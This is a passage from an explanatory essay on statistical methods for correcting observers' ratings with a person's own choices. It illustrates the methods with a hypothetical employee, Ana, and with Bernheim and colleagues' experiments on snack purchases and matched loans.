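It should also group the held-back offers by features that the correction ignores, such as the length of a posting, and by the prediction itself. Of the offers with predictions near 0.8, Ana should accept about 80%. Regressing her choices on the predictions summarises this check in one number, the *calibration slope*, which should be close to 1.

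Testing on random groups of offers shows how well the correction works for more offers of the same kinds. If the employer plans to add more attractive offers next year, it needs a harder test. In their 2015 paper on snack purchases, Bernheim and colleagues divided the snacks into a more popular and a less popular half and chose models that could predict each half from the other, because a price change would make every snack more or less attractive than the ones in the data. The employer could likewise fit the correction on offers with low ratings and test it on offers with high ratings.

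### Whether the intervals are wide enough

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the employer has only one interval for Ana's acceptance rate and doesn't know the true value. It can get around this by treating the hundred anchors as if they were the whole list. Suppose she accepted 46 of them. The employer draws 20 of the hundred at random, calculates the corrected average and its interval, and repeats this 1,000 times. About 950 of the intervals should contain 0.46. (The formula needs the adjustment for a finite list here, because 20 is a large part of 100.)

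If only 870 do, the intervals are too narrow for samples of 20, like those Mani and colleagues found with 20 protein labels. This check tests the formula but not whether the hundred anchors represent the list.

An employer with data on sixty people can test coverage more directly. For each person, it calculates a 95% interval for the difference between the corrected average and the average of the held-back answers, allowing for sampling error in both. About 57 of the 60 intervals should contain zero, and fewer than 54 would be a warning.

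### Checking again later

Ana's preferences and her colleagues' idea of them can both change, so six months later the employer can draw 30 new offers at random, collect the colleagues' ratings and then ask Ana. The difference between the new average gap and the old one has a margin of about 0.16, so the comparison would reveal a large change but not a small one.

To find out who has changed, the employer can ask Ana and her colleagues about some of the old offers again. If Ana's answers differ from her earlier ones more often than her usual inconsistency would explain, her preferences have probably changed. If the colleagues' ratings have shifted, the employer needs to estimate their bias again.

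When a language model supplies the ratings, the employer should run this check with every new version. The employer can reuse Ana's old answers if her preferences haven't changed and the new version hasn't seen those answers. To do so, the employer has the new version rate the old anchors and recalculates the gaps.

### What each failure would look like

Held-back anchors expose some failures and miss others:

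| Failure | Result on held-back anchors | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few anchors | Much larger errors than on the anchors used for fitting | Try a simpler correction |
| A bias that varies between offers | Average error near zero, with large errors for some kinds of offer | Compare errors by kind |
| Unrepresentative anchors | Nothing unusual | Draw new offers at random from the whole list |
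| Colleagues who saw Ana's answers | Errors that are too small | Collect ratings of new offers before asking Ana |

A shortage of anchors is easy to spot because the regression's error is much larger on new anchors than on the ones used to fit it. With 20 coefficients and 40 anchors, the mean squared error would be about 0.06 on those anchors and 0.25 on new ones, which is higher than the error of the raw ratings.

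Unrepresentative anchors are harder to detect because the held-back anchors come from the same source. If the employer took its anchors from Ana's file, the held-back offers would include as few postings as the rest, so the correction would seem to work despite its estimate of 0.51. Testing it on thirty offers drawn at random from the list would show an average error of about 0.16, with a margin of 0.14.

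The same thing happens if Ana's colleagues heard her answers before rating the offers. If they moved their ratings halfway towards her answers, as in the earlier example, the average error would be zero on the held-back anchors but about 0.125 on new offers. The employer could miss the error on new offers with 30 of them, since the margin is again 0.14, but with 60 the margin falls to 0.10. Another sign would be that the colleagues' ratings are far closer to Ana's choices for the old anchors than for the new offers.

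No test against Ana's choices can reveal a mistake that she makes every time, because the held-back choices contain it too.

### Snacks at two prices

Bernheim and colleagues ran a similar test in their 2021 paper, but they calibrated some people's evaluations to other people's real choices. Their laboratory experiment had 365 participants and 189 snack foods. One group of 30 decided whether to buy each snack at 25 cents and at 75 cents, knowing that one of their 378 decisions would count. Other groups, most of about the same size, answered hypothetical questions about the same snacks.

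Participants seem to have taken each decision seriously even though it had only a one-in-378 chance of counting. In an additional group, each real choice had a one-in-five chance of counting, and participants bought about as often. The difference was less than 2 percentage points and not statistically significant. This offers some reassurance to an employer who tells Ana that one of her hundred answers will count, although buying a snack is a much smaller commitment than spending a year in Oslo.

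On average, 28% of participants bought a snack at 25 cents and 20% at 75 cents, so the higher price lowered demand by 7.5 percentage points. Averaged over both prices, hypothetical demand was 31% and real demand was 24%. The hypothetical answers were still informative, with a correlation of 0.75 with real purchases across snacks and prices (0.70 in the 2015 paper). But without correction, they implied that demand dropped by 15.9 points at the higher price, more than twice the real drop.

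Subtracting seven points from every hypothetical figure would correct the average but leave the price effect at −0.159, because correcting the price effect requires a slope adjustment. This is the problem Fitzgerald warns about.

To test their calibration, Bernheim and colleagues simulated a market in which a researcher sees real purchases of each snack at only one price. They made popular snacks more likely to have the higher price, as a shop might. Comparing expensive snacks with cheap ones gave a price effect of −0.025, because the expensive ones were already more popular. Controlling for nutrients and serving size hardly helped, giving estimates of about −0.03.

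The calibration has two steps. The researcher first fits a line that predicts the visible real purchases from the hypothetical answers about the same snack at the same price. The researcher then uses the line to predict purchases at both prices and takes the difference. This gave an effect of −0.079. Since the hypothetical effect was −0.159, the slope of the line must have been about 0.5. They repeated this with other hypothetical questions:

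| Question | Uncorrected price effect | Calibrated price effect |
|---|---|---|
| Would you buy it? | −0.159 | −0.079 |
| The same, after a cheap-talk script | −0.188 | −0.083 |
| How likely are you to buy it? | −0.129 | −0.063 |
| How likely is a typical student of your own gender to buy it? | −0.091 | −0.047 |
| What is the most you would pay? | −0.266 | −0.091 |
| True effect | −0.075 | −0.075 |

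For the two questions about likelihood, only "very likely" counted as a purchase. The question about the most people would pay was a less realistic test because its answers also helped set the simulated prices. When Bernheim and colleagues combined several kinds of evaluation, the calibrated estimates ranged from −0.071 to −0.081.

The question about a typical student is the closest to what Ana's colleagues do, since it asks people to predict someone else's choice. It gave the best uncorrected estimate, but Bernheim and colleagues think this was an accident. Its answers correlated less with real purchases than the standard hypothetical answers did (0.64 compared with 0.75), and less with the change in demand when the price rose (0.25 compared with 0.44). More random answers make the difference in demand between two prices look smaller, which happened to offset the usual exaggeration. Cut-offs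 other than "very likely" gave worse estimates, and a researcher without the real choices could not have known which one to use.

After calibration, the same question gave the least accurate estimate in the table. An uncorrected prediction that happens to be right on average is therefore not evidence that the observers know much, so the employer should also look at correlations and individual errors.

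The calibration predicted the average price effect well, but how demand for a particular snack would respond was harder to predict. In the 2015 paper, the calibration slope for uncorrected hypothetical changes was 0.25, so a snack whose hypothetical response was 10 points higher than another's had a real response about 2.5 points higher on average. Part of this gap came from noise in small groups, and adjusting for that noise raised the slope to 0.52.

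### When only one price is visible

Bernheim and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the researcher sees real purchases at only one of two prices and has to predict demand at the other. When all the visible purchases were at 75 cents, seven versions of the calibration gave price effects between −0.077 and −0.093. When they were all at 25 cents, the estimates ranged from −0.073 to −0.147.

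The second case was harder because stated willingness to pay had limited overlap between the two prices. For nearly every snack, at least half of the participants said they would pay 25 cents. The visible purchases therefore showed almost nothing about what happens when that share is low, as it often was at 75 cents. The relation between stated willingness to pay and real purchases also bends at low values, so a straight line fitted at 25 cents was wrong at 75 cents, and using this measure alone gave −0.147. The shares who said they would buy covered almost the same range at both prices, and using that measure alone gave −0.084.

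A researcher can check overlap by comparing the two sets of hypothetical answers, without knowing any real choices at the new price. Ana's employer could do the same with ratings. If its anchors are rated between 0.4 and 0.9, it is extrapolating when it predicts offers rated 0.1, even if the relation looks perfectly straight among the anchors.

The 2015 paper compared predictions of this kind with simpler ones. Taking changes in the hypothetical answers at face value predicted demand for individual snacks less accurately than assuming that price had no effect. An economic model that inferred price effects from differences in serving size did even worse, predicting an average response nearly three times too large. In the same test, a price cut from 75 to 25 cents, a calibration based on two hypothetical measures predicted that demand would rise by an average of 7.66 percentage points, and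 the actual average rise was 7.50.

In other simulations, Bernheim and colleagues randomly split the snacks into two groups and used real purchases at 75 cents for one group and at 25 cents for the other. The 95% intervals from the 2021 method contained the true effect about 95% of the time. This check was possible only because the experiment recorded what people would do at both prices.

### Loans with and without a matching sponsor

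The other test in the 2021 paper took place on a website where people lend small amounts to borrowers in need. Sponsors promise to match the contributions to some loans, and the test aimed to estimate how much this speeds up fundraising. Sponsors tend to pick loans that lenders like anyway, so a simple comparison of matched and unmatched loans exaggerates the effect.

To learn the true effect of matching, Bernheim and colleagues paid for it on about a tenth of new listings, which gave 109 loans to compare with 982 others. They measured how fast each loan raised money on its first day, on a nearly logarithmic scale. Matching raised this measure by 1.24 (standard error 0.33), which means about three and a half times as fast for a loan that raises more than a few dollars a day. The simple comparison gave 2.55, or about thirteen times as fast, and controlling for the borrower's gender, region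 and sector made that estimate larger.

The evaluations came from 833 online workers, who each saw 30 of 300 loan profiles. The researchers had added or removed the notice about matching in some profiles. The workers guessed how fast each loan would raise money and said how likely they and a typical user would be to lend $25. They also chose the ten loans they would support. Each version of a profile received about 40 evaluations.

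Calibrating these evaluations to the real fundraising speeds gave effects between 0.90 and 1.63, depending on the version of the method. These are much closer to the experiment's estimate of 1.24 than the simple comparison was, but they still range from two and a half to five times as fast. None differed significantly from 1.24, which is weak evidence of accuracy because a difference of less than about 0.8 would usually not have been significant. Someone without the experiment would also have had to decide which version to believe.

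Fewer than a quarter of the workers said they had visited the website, so they may have judged the loans differently from its users. To address this, Bernheim and colleagues measured how well each worker's guesses matched the real speeds of other loans, and kept only workers whose accuracy was above some threshold. After they excluded workers whose guesses tended to run opposite to the real speeds, the estimates were between 1.25 and 1.6. Ana's employer could drop colleagues in the same way, if it decides whether to use a colleague's rating of an offer based only on that colleague's accuracy on other anchors. With a few dozen yes-or-no answers, though, it would probably drop some accurate colleagues by chance.

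For loans that sponsors were already matching, the calibration put the effect of matching at 0.23 or 0.69, less than half of the corresponding estimates for other loans. These lower estimates are plausible, since popular loans may raise money quickly without help. The experiment could not check them because it could only add matching to loans that lacked it.

*Nudges* are small changes in how a choice is presented. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares five field studies of nudges with hypothetical scenarios, using four styles of scenario for each study. The scenarios indicated the direction of the real effects but estimated them imprecisely.

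### When the relation can be trusted

Bernheim and colleagues recommend their method only under certain conditions. The most important is that the relation between evaluations and choices is stable. If two snacks get the same hypothetical answers, people should on average buy them equally often, even if one costs 25 cents and the other 75. In the snack data, the lines relating hypothetical answers to purchases were statistically indistinguishable at the two prices. They have since revised the paper, and their basic method now allows hypothetical bias to vary with the treatment, such as the price.

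For Ana's employer, stability means that a rating of 0.7 corresponds to the same probability of acceptance for every kind of offer. The probabilities differed between social and solitary offers, so they needed separate corrections. Overlap, the other statistical condition, matters most when the employer wants to predict Ana's responses to kinds of offer missing from the anchors.

People who evaluate the options also need to know what the choosers will know. This is easy for a chocolate bar, since a picture tells people nearly everything. It is much harder for a car, which buyers choose after test drives and conversations with friends. Bernheim and colleagues also warn about choices, such as giving up driving for public transport, that would lead people to rearrange other parts of their lives. People may not foresee those changes when they answer a hypothetical question. A year in Oslo is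 that kind of choice, so Ana's own hypothetical answers about it could be wrong.

Finally, the evaluators should be similar to the people who make the real choices, but not the same people. Someone who has already bought a snack at 75 cents may answer accurately about that price but not about 25 cents, because they stick too closely to their earlier decision or exaggerate the effect of the lower price. The calibration can correct a bias that is the same at both prices, but not one that affects only the price the person has not experienced.

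### What this means for a single target

Bernheim and colleagues advise against using their method when each setting, meaning whatever the treatment applies to, is a different person. In the laboratory, each setting was a snack. The same group of people decided about every snack, so one relation between evaluations and choices could hold for all the snacks. With a different person in each setting, that relation could differ from one setting to the next.

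This warning applies to an employer who fits a correction to data from sixty other employees and uses it for Ana. Two people with the same ratings may choose quite differently if colleagues understand one and misjudge the other. The other employees' data can supply a starting estimate, as in the shrinkage formula, but only Ana's choices can show whether the correction works for her.

The warning does not apply if the employer uses only Ana's anchors, because the settings are then offers and the same person decides about all of them. But the snack and loan experiments don't show that the correction will work, because their predictions were about the combined behaviour of many people.

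The 2015 paper gives three reasons why Bernheim and colleagues chose to predict groups. One is that a single person would have to supply both the evaluations and the real choices, and giving one could influence the other. Anchoring avoids this problem because Ana's colleagues supply the evaluations. The other two reasons still apply to Ana. Researchers rarely have many choices by the same person, and individual quirks tend to average out in a large group. Each real purchase rate in the snack experiment was the average of 30 decisions, while each of Ana's anchors is a single decision, so its variance due to chance can be up to 30 times as large.

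None of the studies discussed so far had many observers rate a large set of options for one person, corrected the ratings with some of that person's choices, and tested the corrected ratings on the remaining choices. The medical studies had only one surrogate per patient, Vazire's observers rated personality traits, and the panels of language-model judges were not predicting one person's choices.

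A direct test would be feasible. Sixty people could each answer questions about a hundred randomly drawn options, knowing that one of their answers, chosen by lottery, would have real consequences. Beforehand, twelve acquaintances of each person would rate the same options for that person and say which they themselves would choose. The researchers could then fit the correction on 10, 20, 40 or 70 of each person's answers and compare its accuracy on the rest with that of the predictions in the table at the start of this section. They would learn how large the shared bias usually is, how much it varies between people and between kinds of option, and for how many of the sixty the correction made predictions worse.
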